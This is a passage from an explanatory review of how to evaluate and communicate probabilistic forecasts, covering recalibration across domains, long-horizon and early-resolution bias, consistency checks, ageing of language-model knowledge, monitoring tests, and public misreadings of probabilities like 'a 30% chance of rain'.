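The repair survived the passage of several months but not the move to another exchange. On Kalshi it worsened the calibration of both models.

A recalibration rule fitted in one subject area can fail in another if the base rate changes. Suppose a maker fits a rule on questions where 20% resolve "yes" and then applies it where 40% do. The odds of "yes" rise from 0.25 to 0.67. If the system separates events from non-events equally well in both areas, the rule will make the odds of every new forecast too low by a factor of 2.7, so an event with a 50% chance will get a forecast of 27%.

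The paper's own method did better on Kalshi. It uses a small language model, trained on human forecasts as well as outcomes, that takes the question and the original forecast as input. For Qwen3-32B, it lowered the Brier score to 0.228 and the calibration error to 0.059. Including the question may let the method correct forecasts differently for different kinds of question, which a single curve can't do.

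For an area with no resolved forecasts, partial pooling can only apply the average correction from other areas. In the example where areas typically differ by five points, the true gap in a new area could easily be ten points above or below that average. Le's model of market slopes predicted a missing combination of area, horizon and trade size fairly well from the others, but did poorly when Le left out a whole subject area. Until enough questions in a new area have resolved, its users are better served by the original forecast and a plain warning that nobody has tested it there than by a correction based on other areas.

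## Does calibration hold for distant events, and as the system ages?

A good calibration record can mislead users if it covers forecasts a month ahead and they are asking about the next five years. It can also mislead them if it is two years old, because the system's knowledge may have gone stale or the world may have changed since. An evaluator can separate the effects of horizon and ageing by varying one at a time. To measure the effect of horizon, they can ask one version of a system on one day about events a month, a year and three years away. To measure ageing, they can ask the same version a fresh set of one-month questions every month. Many tests do neither. Li and colleagues, for example, list as a limitation that they treated questions resolving weeks after a model's training cutoff the same as those resolving months after it.

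### Why skill falls with distance and calibration need not

Weather forecasts get less accurate with lead time because small errors in the measured state of the atmosphere grow. After roughly two weeks, little remains to distinguish one day from another. A forecaster who knows this can stay calibrated by moving towards the base rate. In the imaginary town where it rains on 60 of 200 days, calibrated forecasts might look like this:

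| Lead time | Forecasts | Mean Brier score | Variance of the forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One day | 90% on 50 days, 10% on 150 | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| Five days | 60% on 50 days, 20% on 150 | 0.18 | 0.03 |
| Two weeks or more | 30% every day | 0.21 | 0 |

All three sets are perfectly calibrated, but the forecaster loses discrimination. A forecaster who still said 90% and 10% two weeks ahead would be badly overconfident.

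A forecaster must know the base rate to move towards it. Weather services have decades of records, but nobody has a comparable record for new technologies or new kinds of war. A distant forecast can therefore be miscalibrated as well as uninformative. *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026) had language models forecast a simulated world that advances in turns. Their average Brier score rose from 0.205 at 30 turns ahead to 0.264 at 210, with a peak of 0.287 in between. When a calibrated forecaster gives an event probability *p*, its expected score is *p*(1 − *p*), which is at most 0.25. Unless the outcomes were unlucky, the models were too confident about the far future.

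Comparing different questions is a poor way to measure how a forecast's horizon affects its accuracy, because people ask different things about next month than about next decade. In niplav's *Range and Forecasting Accuracy*, forecasts on the same question became more accurate as resolution approached, both on Metaculus and on PredictionBook, a site where people record predictions. Across different questions, the relationship between horizon and accuracy was unclear on Metaculus and absent on PredictionBook.

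Horizon can also change which system is best. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) found that some language models beat market prices well before resolution, but that markets adjusted to late news faster and were more accurate near the end. The markets' weakness at long range may come partly from their design, because traders have little reason to tie up money for two years to correct a small error. This may help explain why Le found that most prices more than a month before resolution were too close to 50%. *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (2026) tested this in a simulated market of AI traders. Lengthening the horizon from four days to two years made prices less accurate, and paying interest on the traders' positions removed about 83% of the effect.

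### Forecasts of several years or more

Tetlock and Dan Gardner wrote in *Superforecasting* (2015) that the accuracy of the experts in Tetlock's early research declined towards chance for events about five years away. Some slow-moving matters are easier to forecast. In 2024 Tetlock, Karvetski and two colleagues scored forecasts that experts had made in 1988 and 1997 for the next 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting which borders would change.

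The largest recent attempt is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, in which 169 superforecasters and subject experts answered 172 questions about dangers to humanity, some reaching to 2100. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, only 38 questions have resolved, all short-range. The next group resolves in 2030. Participants' accuracy on the 38 questions was almost uncorrelated with their views on risks by 2100, so the early results do not show whose long-range forecasts to believe.

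Individual participants also failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The Institute attributes this partly to the many unlikely events that did not happen. Sempere (2023), in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, warns that "no change" does well until something changes. A short record can therefore favour a forecaster who ignores a rare risk. Suppose a catastrophe has a 2% chance each year, which leaves a 67% chance that 20 years pass without one. In each quiet year, a forecaster who says 0% gets a perfect Brier score, and one who correctly says 2% scores 0.0004 worse. When the catastrophe comes, the second forecaster scores 0.0396 better, enough to make up for 99 quiet years.

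There is no track record for some of the most important questions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that nobody can score forecasts of when AI will match general human intelligence until it does, and that good calibration on whether a model will reach a certain test score by next year may not carry over to those forecasts.

### The bias from questions that resolve early

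Scoring only the long-range questions that have resolved so far biases the record, because a question such as "Will it happen by 2035?" can resolve "yes" at any time but usually cannot resolve "no" until 2035.

Suppose that at the start of 2026 a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives each of 100 events a 40% chance of happening by the end of 2035, and that 40 of them will happen, four each year. By the end of 2027, eight questions have resolved, all "yes", so events given a 40% chance seem to happen 100% of the time. The record will look like this until the other 60 questions resolve "no" at the end of 2035.

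A real case shows how far the bias can go. *An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions* looked at 41 questions about when some AI milestone would occur. Seven had resolved, six of them earlier than predicted, which suggests that the forecasters expected progress to be too slow. The analysis then counted every question that the forecasters had expected to resolve by then:

| Forecast chance of resolving by then | Questions | Resolved |
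|---|---|---|
| 25–50% | 4 | 1 |
| 50–75% | 2 | 1 |
| At least 75% | 5 | 2 |

Even at the bottom of each range, the forecasts imply that nearly six of these 11 questions would resolve, and four did. If anything, the forecasters expected events to happen too soon, but 11 questions are too few to establish that.

The simplest remedy is to score a question only after its scheduled resolution date, even if the answer came sooner. But long-range questions then go unscored for years, and Paleka and colleagues warn that restricting a test to questions that fit its time window can make its topics less typical. A better plan is to ask from the start for the probability that each event will happen by various intermediate dates. The forecaster in the example should have given each event an 8% chance of happening by the end of 2027. Eight of the 100 did, and all 100 forecasts could have been scored after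 two years.

### Checks that need no outcomes

Related forecasts have to be consistent with each other, and anyone can check this on the day they are made. If an event happens by the end of 2028, it has also happened by the end of 2030, so the probability for the end of 2030 can't be lower than the one for the end of 2028.

Suppose a system gives a 40% chance that an event happens by the end of 2028 and a 30% chance that it happens by the end of 2030, and is willing to bet at those odds. A trader sells the system a share for 40 cents that pays $1 if the event happens by the first date. The trader then buys a share from the system for 30 cents that pays $1 if it happens by the second. If the event happens by the end of 2028, the two payments cancel. If it happens in 2029 or 2030, the trader collects $1 and owes nothing. If it hasn't happened by then, neither share pays. The trader makes at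 least ten cents in every case.

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, turn this idea into a measure, the profit a trader could guarantee against a simulated market that starts from the system's forecasts. For an earlier date with probability *p* and a later one with a lower probability *q*, it works out as

$$-2\log\left(\sqrt{pq}+\sqrt{(1-p)(1-q)}\right).$$

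A score of 0.01 or more counts as a failure. The pair 40% and 30% scores 0.011 and fails. The pair 4% and 1% also fails, at 0.010, because the measure is stricter near 0% and 100%. The FiveThirtyNine bot gave a 35% chance of a nuclear-armed Iran before 2030 and 30% before 2040, which would score 0.003 and pass. Some tolerance is necessary because language models give slightly different answers each time.

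The measure covers ten such rules, including that the chances of an event happening and not happening must add up to 100%. OpenAI's o1-mini, a strong reasoning model at the time, broke the rule in the 2028 and 2030 example in 27% of cases built from forecasting-platform questions and 18% of cases built from news articles.

Forecasts can also be consistent with each other and still need checking. If a system in December 2026 gives an event a 20% chance of happening by the end of 2028 and a 21% chance by the end of 2030, the two forecasts don't contradict each other. But they imply that if the event hasn't happened by the end of 2028, it has only a 1.25% chance of happening in the next two years (0.01/0.80). With a steady risk, that chance would also be 20%, and the forecast for 2030 would be 36%. The system may have a reason for the drop, such as an election in 2028, or it may have ignored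 the date in the question.

Other checks follow one set of events over time. If a forecast makes full use of what is known, nobody can predict which way it will move next, so each revision is unrelated to the forecast before it. The variances then add:

$$\text{Var(later forecast)}=\text{Var(earlier forecast)}+\text{Var(revision)}.$$

Forecasts of the same events should therefore spread out as the events approach, as in the rain table, where their variance rises from 0 to 0.03 to 0.12. The economists Andrew Patton and Allan Timmermann developed formal tests of such bounds in 2012 and applied them to the US Federal Reserve's economic forecasts. Some of the tests, such as the one for whether average squared error grows with the horizon, require outcomes. Others, including the one on spread, require only the forecasts. If a system's three-year forecasts vary more than its one-month forecasts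 for the same events, the forecasts imply that more information was available three years ahead than one month ahead.

There is also a limit on how much forecasts should move. Across many questions, the sum of a question's squared revisions should average no more than the starting value of *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 for a forecast that starts at 50%. If a forecast goes from 50% to 70%, then to 30%, back to 70% and to 30% again, its squared revisions total 0.04 + 3 × 0.16 = 0.52. This can happen on a single question by chance, but a system that does it routinely is overreacting to news.

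Passing these checks doesn't prove that forecasts are accurate. One system could give 2% for 2028 and 4% for 2030, and another 50% and 75%. Both would pass, though they can't both be right. A system that answers 50% to everything passes the date and opposites checks and stays within all the bounds on spread and movement.

Consistency may still be useful as a sign of quality. Across the forecasters that Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues tested, scores on a check of conditional probabilities correlated with Brier scores at 0.92 on platform questions and 0.71 on news questions. For a check comparing earlier and later dates, the correlations were only 0.51 and 0.21. Part of the correlation arises because better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate. Adjusting a model's forecasts to make them more consistent did not reliably improve its accuracy, so training for consistency would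 make it a poor measure of quality. The project also includes 3,000 consistency checks on questions that resolve by the end of 2028, so researchers will eventually be able to test whether consistency predicted accuracy several years ahead.

### Forecasts of AI progress

AI progress is a good test case because many people made numerical forecasts and actual progress has already overtaken a number of them. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts and found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it by less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it.

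| Forecast | Expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics (Todd) | 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test (Todd) | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task AI can do with 80% reliability (most forecasters) | 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic (superforecasters) | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
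| AI solves a major open problem in mathematics (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | about 2054 | September 2026 |

Even forecasting only a few months ahead did not help much. According to Alexander, top human and AI forecasters in the summer of 2026 gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem that year, but it solved one in September.

Todd's scoring is susceptible to a version of the early-resolution bias. In October, a forecast for the end of 2026 could already have proved too slow, but most forecasts that were too fast could not yet have been proved wrong. The share of forecasts that were too slow may therefore fall, although those in the table were too slow by wide margins. Todd also lists some forecasts that were not too slow. Most forecasters correctly expected little effect on employment and economic growth so far, and Todd's own forecast of $225 billion in revenue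 for the leading AI companies may prove too high.

Some experts told Alexander that forecasting AI poses no special problem. One argument for this view is that the misses are not independent. Mathematics scores, programming scores and revenue all depend on how fast AI improves in general, so one wrong belief about that speed would produce every miss in the table. Todd's account fits this argument. In early 2025 it was unclear whether a recent acceleration would last, and Todd's forecasts were often halfway between the faster trend and the slower one.

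Such a forecast can be reasonable. Suppose the two trends are equally likely, and each of ten milestones has a 90% chance of happening under the fast trend and a 10% chance under the slow one. The forecaster should then give each milestone a 50% chance. But either about nine will happen or about one will, and the forecaster will look badly miscalibrated in both cases. As with other clustered outcomes, the ten results provide little more evidence of miscalibration than one would, because they all depend on the same trend.

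This defence gets weaker each time the same error recurs. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%, to the results that AI later achieved on four benchmarks. Forecasters in 2025 could have learned from several of these misses, but they still underestimated the pace of AI progress. The tournament's participants expected cheaper green hydrogen and far more carbon capture than the world got, so they were not simply pessimistic about technology. AI forecasters seem to make the same error about science. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) reports that models including GPT-5.4 overestimated how long advances would take, and that their predictions clustered on a few dates.

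Whether this is one error or many matters for correcting the forecasts, but it matters little to a user, since someone who asks ten questions about AI gets the same error in all ten answers. Moving every AI forecast towards faster progress would have helped in 2025 but would do harm if progress slowed, and two or three periods are too few to fit a correction. Nardo (2026) adds in *Forecasting alpha is running out* that the people with the best records on AI earned them on technical questions. The technical predictions in *What 2026 Looks Like*, a well-known 2021 scenario, mostly held up, but the political and cultural ones mostly didn't. Nardo expects politics to matter more from now on.

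### How a model's knowledge ages

A language model's knowledge of the world ends at its training cutoff, the date of the latest text it learned from. *Are LLMs Prescient?* (Dai, Teehan and Ren, 2024) measured the effect on accuracy with about 31,500 questions generated from daily news between 2020 and 2024. Average accuracy fell from 65% to 51% on true-or-false questions, where guessing gives 50%, and from 58% to 52% on multiple-choice questions with four options. For many models, accuracy fell faster after the training cutoff. GPT-4's accuracy on multiple-choice questions fell by about 4% a year before its cutoff and 19% a year after it.

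Searching for news reduced the loss of accuracy but didn't eliminate it. Most models still declined slightly when they received the article containing the answer, which suggests that they lacked recent news and had also become worse at interpreting it. These results cover models from 2024 and earlier, and they measure accuracy rather than calibration. For events before a model's cutoff, they measure memory rather than forecasting. Some models scored worse partly because they refused to answer, and the question set includes over-specific questions, a problem described earlier.

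Newer evidence suggests that knowledge fades gradually and at different times in different subjects. *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (2026) found that models knew recent medical guidelines less well than older ones, with a roughly steady decline and no sharp drop at the cutoff. The paper suggests that this is because newer guidelines appear less often in the training text. In *FinCutBench* (2026), a test of financial knowledge, Claude Haiku 5.5's knowledge ran out in March 2026 for market movements, June for industries and supply chains, and August for economic policy, differences that a single published cutoff date would hide.

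It is less clear how much ageing harms current AI forecasters. Four of the five leading models that Zhang and Stadie tested did better soon after their cutoffs, but the gaps shrank sharply when the researchers scored all five over the same period. Differences between the periods may therefore explain some of the apparent decline.

A system can also become less reliable as the world changes, even if its own knowledge stays the same. Recalibration rules can fail when the base rate changes over time, just as they can when applied to a different subject area. A model that learned how central banks behave under low inflation may do badly when inflation returns.

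### Monitoring a system in use

Old test results should count for less than recent ones. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) found that language models do best on text from years close to their training data, and worse on later years than on earlier ones, and argues that the value of a test result depends on its age. An evaluator can account for this with a rolling score, the average over the latest few hundred resolved questions. A shorter window shows changes in performance sooner but is noisier. If individual Brier scores have a standard deviation of 0.27, as in an earlier example, the standard error is 0.027 for a window of 100 independent questions and 0.014 for a window of 400.

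An evaluator tracking a rolling score should compare the system with a benchmark on the same questions, such as the market price or the base rate, because a run of hard questions makes any forecaster look as if it were declining. Questions should enter the window on their scheduled resolution dates, even if they resolve sooner, because counting early "yes" answers as they arrive would distort the score. Each forecast horizon also needs its own window, since the score for one-year forecasts reflects the system as it was a year ago.

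Looking at the score repeatedly creates another problem. An evaluator who runs a new test every month, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. Sequential tests avoid this by treating the evaluation as a series of bets against the system:

1. Start with an imaginary stake of 1 and choose the error to look for, such as events given 80% happening only 70% of the time.
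2. When an event given 80% happens, multiply the stake by 0.70/0.80, or 0.875. When it doesn't, multiply by 0.30/0.20, or 1.5.
3. Raise the alarm if the stake ever reaches 20.

If the system is calibrated, the stake stays the same on average, since 0.8 × 0.875 + 0.2 × 1.5 = 1. The mathematician Jean Ville proved in 1939 that, for a calibrated system, the chance of such a stake ever reaching 20 is at most one in 20, however often anyone checks it. If the true rate is 70%, the alarm comes after about 110 forecasts on average. The fixed test described earlier needed 137 forecasts to have an 80% chance of detecting the shortfall. Questions that depend on the same event should count as one bet.

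The method is slow to detect when a system that started well gets worse with age, because the stake shrinks towards zero during the good years and takes a long time to recover. Evaluators can fix this by resetting the stake to 1 whenever it falls below 1. A false alarm will then come eventually, so they need a higher threshold. With a threshold of 1,000, false alarms from a calibrated system come at least 1,000 forecasts apart on average.

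When the model changes, the system needs a new test right away, because the old record comes from a different forecaster. It is best to run the test before the switch, when both versions can answer the same open questions on the same day with the same search tools. As with any two forecasters, comparing them can take hundreds of independent questions. Consistency checks give a result the same day and can catch a serious fault before any question resolves. The maker should also refit any recalibration rule, because the new version may make different errors. All this depends on recording which version made each forecast, even when a supplier updates a model without changing its name.

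No version will still be in use when its ten-year forecasts resolve. Evaluators can instead ask each new version the same long-range questions and record the answers. If the forecasts use the available evidence well, the estimates should rise about as often as they fall from one version to the next. If version after version predicts an earlier date for an AI milestone, the forecast dates have probably been too late all along, and users can learn this years before the milestone arrives.

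## How do non-experts understand a stated probability?

People can misunderstand even a well-calibrated forecast. Someone who hears "a 30% chance of rain" may think it will certainly rain for about a third of the day. They may also call the forecast wrong if the day stays dry, or trust the forecaster less for admitting doubt. Most of the evidence comes from weather forecasts, climate reports, election forecasts and official statistics.

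### What is it 30% of?

A percentage is a share of a group of cases, which psychologists call the reference class. A forecast for a single event doesn't specify that group, so people supply their own. *A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow* (Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues, 2005) describes a psychiatrist who told patients that the antidepressant Prozac carried a 30–50% chance of sexual problems. The psychiatrist meant that three to five of every ten patients have such problems, but many patients expected to have problems in 30–50% of their own sexual encounters.

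In autumn 2002, Gigerenzer and colleagues asked 750 people in five cities what "a 30% chance of rain tomorrow" means. New York's media had given such probabilities since 1965, Amsterdam's since 1975 and Berlin's since the late 1980s. In Milan they appeared only online, and in Athens the mass media didn't use them. People picked the best and the worst of three readings:

- **Region:** it will rain tomorrow in 30% of the region.
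- **Time:** it will rain tomorrow for 30% of the time.
- **Days:** it will rain on 30% of the days like tomorrow.

When meteorologists give a 30% chance of rain tomorrow, they mean that it will rain on 30% of days like tomorrow. About two-thirds of New Yorkers chose this "days" reading, and about a quarter chose "time", meaning that it will rain for 30% of the day. In the four European cities, only a fifth to a third chose "days". "Time" was the most common choice there, and people most often picked "days" as the worst answer. Some people offered their own readings, such as that three in ten meteorologists expect rain. People who had lived with such forecasts for more of their lives were only slightly more likely to choose "days" (a correlation of 0.2).

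Anyone who chooses "time" or "region" expects rain for certain. But the choice made little difference to when people said they would take an umbrella. On average, the chance of rain had to reach 56% for those who chose "days", 54% for "time" and 51% for "region". The same mistake could matter much more to a farmer, who might delay a harvest over a 20% chance of rain.

Later surveys consistently found that many people are confused, but the proportion varied. Fleischhut, Herzog and Hertwig (2020), in *Weather Literacy in Times of Climate Change*, asked the question of a representative sample of 1,004 people in Germany. Only 23% chose "days", and 47% chose "region". Of 144 experts at the German weather service, 77% chose "days".

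The wording of the answers explains part of the problem. *Not as gloomy as we thought* (2018) found that Americans rated "days like tomorrow" the hardest of five readings to understand and imagine. The researchers replaced it with a statement that 30% of "the ensemble of tomorrow's forecasts" show rain, meaning computer simulations. Of those who chose one of the readings on offer, 67% chose the correct one, compared with 53% in an earlier survey that used "days". But in a pilot, 29% of people thought the new sentence was about forecasters' opinions, and the main test didn't offer that misreading as a separate answer. Some of the improvement may therefore come from people who still thought the percentage described forecasters' opinions. Another question in the same test gives clearer evidence, with 73% recognising that it might not rain at all.

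The "region" reading is also sometimes closer to correct than the surveys imply. The US National Weather Service defines the chance of rain as the chance at any given point in the forecast area. If a forecaster is sure that showers will cover 30% of a region but can't tell where, every house in it has a 30% chance of rain. In 1980 the meteorologist Allan Murphy and three colleagues surveyed 79 people in Oregon, mostly students. Only 3% chose the "time" reading and 3% an "area" reading. Respondents mainly had trouble distinguishing rain at a particular point from rain somewhere in the area.

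Gigerenzer and colleagues recommend adding a sentence that names the reference class, the set of cases a probability refers to. For a 30% chance of rain, the sentence would say that in three out of ten cases when meteorologists make this prediction, at least a trace of rain falls the next day. Such a sentence also works for events without close precedents. A forecast that gives a 12% chance of a ceasefire can include a note that about 12 in 100 of the events the system puts at 12% happen. The note is true only if the system is calibrated on such questions.

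People also misjudge uncertainty when a forecast leaves out the probability, because they have to guess how uncertain the forecast is. Fleischhut and colleagues asked people to imagine ten summer days on which the forecast predicted a local thunderstorm for the next afternoon. The median answer was that four of the ten storms would fail to appear, but the true figure was about eight.

### Probability words

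The UN's climate panel, the IPCC, expresses probabilities with a fixed set of words, each of which stands for a range. In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) tested whether readers understand these words as intended. They showed 223 people from a university community 13 sentences based on the panel's 2007 report. For each sentence, people gave their best estimate of the intended probability and the lowest and highest values it could have.

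One group saw only the words, while another could also open the panel's table of definitions at any time. The table below shows how many people in these two groups gave a range entirely within the intended one.

| Term | Intended probability | Words only | With access to the definitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | over 90% | 3% | 6% |
| Likely | over 66% | 8% | 16% |
| Unlikely | under 33% | 9% | 24% |
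| Very unlikely | under 10% | 5% | 8% |

This is a strict test, since a reader who takes "very likely" to mean 85–95% fails it. But about half of each group gave a range for "very unlikely" that was entirely outside the intended one. People's best estimates were also too close to 50%, especially for the most extreme terms. Three of the six sentences with "unlikely" or "very unlikely" contained a double negative. This might have confused people, but Budescu and colleagues found no systematic differences between sentences that used the same term.

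Two more groups saw a numerical range printed beside each term, and Budescu and colleagues found that this improved communication. They later repeated the comparison in 24 countries and 17 languages. According to Fordham University, where Budescu works, the vast majority of readers in that study took "very likely" to mean around 70%. Budescu told SciDev.Net that such cautious readings could lead people to underestimate how likely some events are. Printing the numbers beside the words doubled the share of readers who understood the most extreme terms as intended, but most may still have misread "very likely", since only a small minority had read it correctly without the numbers.

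The meaning of a word like "likely" also depends on the subject. *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale* found that some users in Scotland put "likely" below 10% and others at 100%. Ten of 19 professional avalanche forecasters put it at 50% or less, and one thought it meant that 8 slopes in 100 would avalanche. Forecasters may regard even a 10% chance of setting off an avalanche as high. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, a review of the research, reports that people interpret such words very differently, and that studies disagree about how consistently each person interprets them. If an AI forecaster gives an event a 65% chance and calls it "likely" in its explanation, the explanation should therefore repeat the number.

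### Chances of winning and shares of the vote

In an election, people can confuse a candidate's chance of winning with the candidate's expected share of the vote. If forecasters expect a candidate to get a share of μ percent, and the error in that estimate is normally distributed with a standard deviation of σ points, the chance of winning a two-way race is

$$P(\text{win})=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu-50}{\sigma}\right),$$

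where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. An expected share of 55% gives an 87% chance of winning if σ is 4.4 points, but only 69% if σ is 10.

Westwood, Messing and Lelkes (2020), in *Projecting Confidence*, showed 4,151 Americans a forecast for an imaginary Senate race, giving one candidate's expected vote share, chance of winning, or both. The expected share varied at random from 45% to 55%, so the candidate was sometimes ahead and sometimes behind. Everyone then estimated both numbers. These are the average answers for a candidate with 55% of the expected vote:

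| Forecast shown | Estimated vote share | Estimated chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| 55% of the vote | 56.5% | 59.6% |
| 87% chance of winning | 64.6% | 69.9% |

People who saw the probability of winning thought the race looked like a landslide, while those who saw the vote share for the same race thought it looked close to a toss-up. Half of the people who saw a vote share also saw a margin of error of two points. The margin had no effect on their answers, even though 55% give or take two points, taken literally, is an almost certain win.

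Some people mixed up a candidate's chance of winning with the candidate's expected share of the vote. Among those who saw only the chance of winning, 8.6% gave an expected vote share within one percentage point of it. This fell to 2.1% among people who saw both numbers, but they estimated the chance of winning less accurately than people who saw only that chance. Someone who saw 87% and answered 70% may have understood the number but doubted it, because after the 2016 election people had reason to think that forecasters were overconfident.

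Westwood and colleagues also had 1,171 people play a voting game for money. In each round, players could pay $1 to vote for their team, then won or lost $2 depending on the result. When the forecast chance of winning was 20 points away from 50%, players voted 3.4 percentage points less often than when it was 50%. Changes in the expected vote share had no detectable effect, although these shares ranged only from 40% to 60%. The effect of the probability was no weaker among players who were good with numbers, and it remained after the researchers excluded players who had misremembered the forecast. Explaining the number more clearly might therefore not change this behaviour. Real voters also have motives that the game left out, such as a sense of duty.

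### Why a 70% forecast looks wrong when the event doesn't happen

People often turn a probability into a yes-or-no prediction. As Westwood and colleagues explain, someone who hears that a candidate has an 85% chance of winning expects a win, which may be why so many people said forecasters got the 2016 election wrong. An Italian meteorologist told Gigerenzer and colleagues that journalists do the same with weather forecasts, converting percentages into "it will rain" or "it will not rain".

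The umbrella question suggests a practical reason for this. People who take an umbrella whenever the chance of rain exceeds about 55% will treat a 70% forecast as advice to take one. If the day stays dry, they have carried it for nothing and the advice seems bad. Misreading the reference class can also make a forecast seem bad. Fleischhut and colleagues point out that someone who thinks 30% means rain over 30% of the area expects rain somewhere, so a completely dry day looks like a false alarm.

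When the less likely outcome of a one-off event happens, people have no repeats of that event to compare it with. A weather forecaster can point to all the days given a 70% chance of rain and show that about three in ten stayed dry. An election happens once, so its forecaster has to point to forecasts of other events.

A miss should lower a reader's opinion of the forecaster a little. But one outcome, as with Polymarket and Metaculus in 2024, is weak evidence unless the forecast was extreme. Readers who declare the forecaster discredited or vindicated after one event are overinterpreting it.

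*Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers* (2019) confirmed an earlier finding that when a low-probability forecast proved inaccurate, forecasters who had used a number kept more credibility than those who had used words. Readers may take "unlikely" to mean that the event won't happen, while "a 20% chance" reminds them that it could. The finding covers only inaccurate low-probability forecasts, so it doesn't show that numbers make forecasters more credible in general.

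### Does admitting uncertainty cost trust?

Experts often fear that admitting uncertainty will make them look incompetent. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports four online experiments with 4,249 people that tested whether it does. In one experiment, everyone read that an estimated 1,484,000 people in the UK were unemployed. Some saw only that number, some also saw a range from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, and others were also told that there was some uncertainty and the number could be somewhat higher or lower. Everyone then rated the number and the people who had produced it.

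The table gives the combined effects across the four experiments, in standard deviations. An effect of −0.15 means that average trust was 0.15 standard deviations lower than among people who saw no statement of uncertainty.

| Statement of uncertainty | Trust in the number | Trust in its source |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical range | −0.15 | −0.03 |
| Sentence in words | −0.55 | −0.21 |

The range barely lowered trust in the source. The vague sentence lowered it more, perhaps because people dislike an uncertainty whose size they don't know. Adding only "estimated" or "around" didn't lower trust, but it didn't make people think the number was more uncertain either.

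Van der Bles and colleagues ran a test on the BBC News website, where 1,531 readers of an article about unemployment answered a short survey. Some had seen the unemployment rate given as 3.9%, and others had seen "an estimated 3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)". Those who saw the range thought the figure was slightly less certain, but they trusted it and the statisticians behind it about as much as the other readers did.

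Some loss of trust in a number can be justified. If readers thought the unemployment figure was exact, they should trust it less once they know the margin of error. It is more worrying that making the unemployment range half or twice as wide didn't significantly change how uncertain people thought the number was. Van der Bles and colleagues suggest that people couldn't tell whether a range was wide or narrow without something to compare it with.

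Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, repeated the comparison between numerical and vague statements of uncertainty with 10,519 people in 12 countries early in the covid-19 pandemic. The text said that about 17% of infected people in their seventies needed hospital care. Adding a range of 10–34% lowered trust in the number by 0.15 points on a seven-point scale and had no significant effect on trust in the source. Adding a vague sentence about uncertainty instead lowered trust in the number by 0.26 points and trust in the source by 0.12 points.

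Those figures described the present, but in a second study Kerr and colleagues gave 2,309 people in the UK either the current number of covid-19 deaths per day or a projection for the following week. When the figures came without any statement of uncertainty, people saw the projection as less certain but didn't trust it less. Adding a range had no significant effect on trust in either figure or its source. The vague sentence again lowered trust in the number but not in the source.

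Other studies have found different results. Kerr and colleagues cite one in which people who saw a range for projected covid-19 deaths reported less trust in scientists than those who saw a single number. They also cite studies of earthquake and climate projections in which stating some kinds of uncertainty raised trust. These studies differ in their topics, their ways of expressing uncertainty and their questions about trust, so it isn't clear why their results conflict.

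These experiments don't establish how people react to a range around a probability, such as "70%, but anywhere from 55% to 85%". They put ranges around quantities, whereas a forecast of 70% already expresses uncertainty about the event. They also measured people's stated trust rather than how much they relied on a number, and reliance matters more for confidence displays in AI tools.

### Which format works best?

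Probabilities can improve people's decisions even if people don't fully understand them. In 2012 the psychologists Susan Joslyn and Jared LeClerc published three experiments in which people played the manager of a road maintenance company. Each night they saw a temperature forecast and decided whether to pay to salt the roads or risk a penalty if they froze. Those who also saw the chance of freezing made better decisions and trusted the forecast more than those who saw only the temperature. They were also less reluctant to act when the forecasts became less accurate. Advice on whether to salt didn't improve decisions by itself, but people did best with both the advice and the probability.

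**Frequencies**, such as "3 out of 10", make the reference class easier to state, but they can also change how serious a risk feels. The psychiatrist's patients seemed more at ease with frequencies, because these corrected an alarming mistake. Frequencies had the opposite effect in an experiment that Paul Slovic and two colleagues published in 2000. In it, 41% of clinicians refused to discharge a patient called Mr Jones when they read that 20 out of every 100 patients like him would commit a violent act, compared with 21% when they read that such patients had a 20% chance of doing so. Frequencies don't guarantee understanding either. *Not as gloomy as we thought* concludes that earlier attempts to clarify rain forecasts with different formats and explanations had brought slight improvements at best.

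**Ranges** can help people see that a temperature forecast is uncertain, but drawing them on a chart can mislead. Joslyn and Sonia Savelli reported in 2013 that when a chart showed the range for a single temperature, some people mistook its ends for the day's high and the night's low. Giving the same range in plain text worked better.

**Charts of possible outcomes** have done better than text in other settings. In a 2018 experiment, Michael Fernandes and colleagues had people decide when to leave for a bus, with money at stake. Some people saw a chart of 50 dots, each representing an equally likely arrival time. Their decisions earned 97% of the best possible expected payoff, about five percentage points more than the decisions of people who saw only a single predicted time. The dots also led to better decisions than written probabilities. This doesn't necessarily contradict the temperature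 result, because the charts and the decisions were different. A dot chart lets a traveller count how many of the possible arrival times are too early, whereas a bar between two temperatures looks like an ordinary weather chart.

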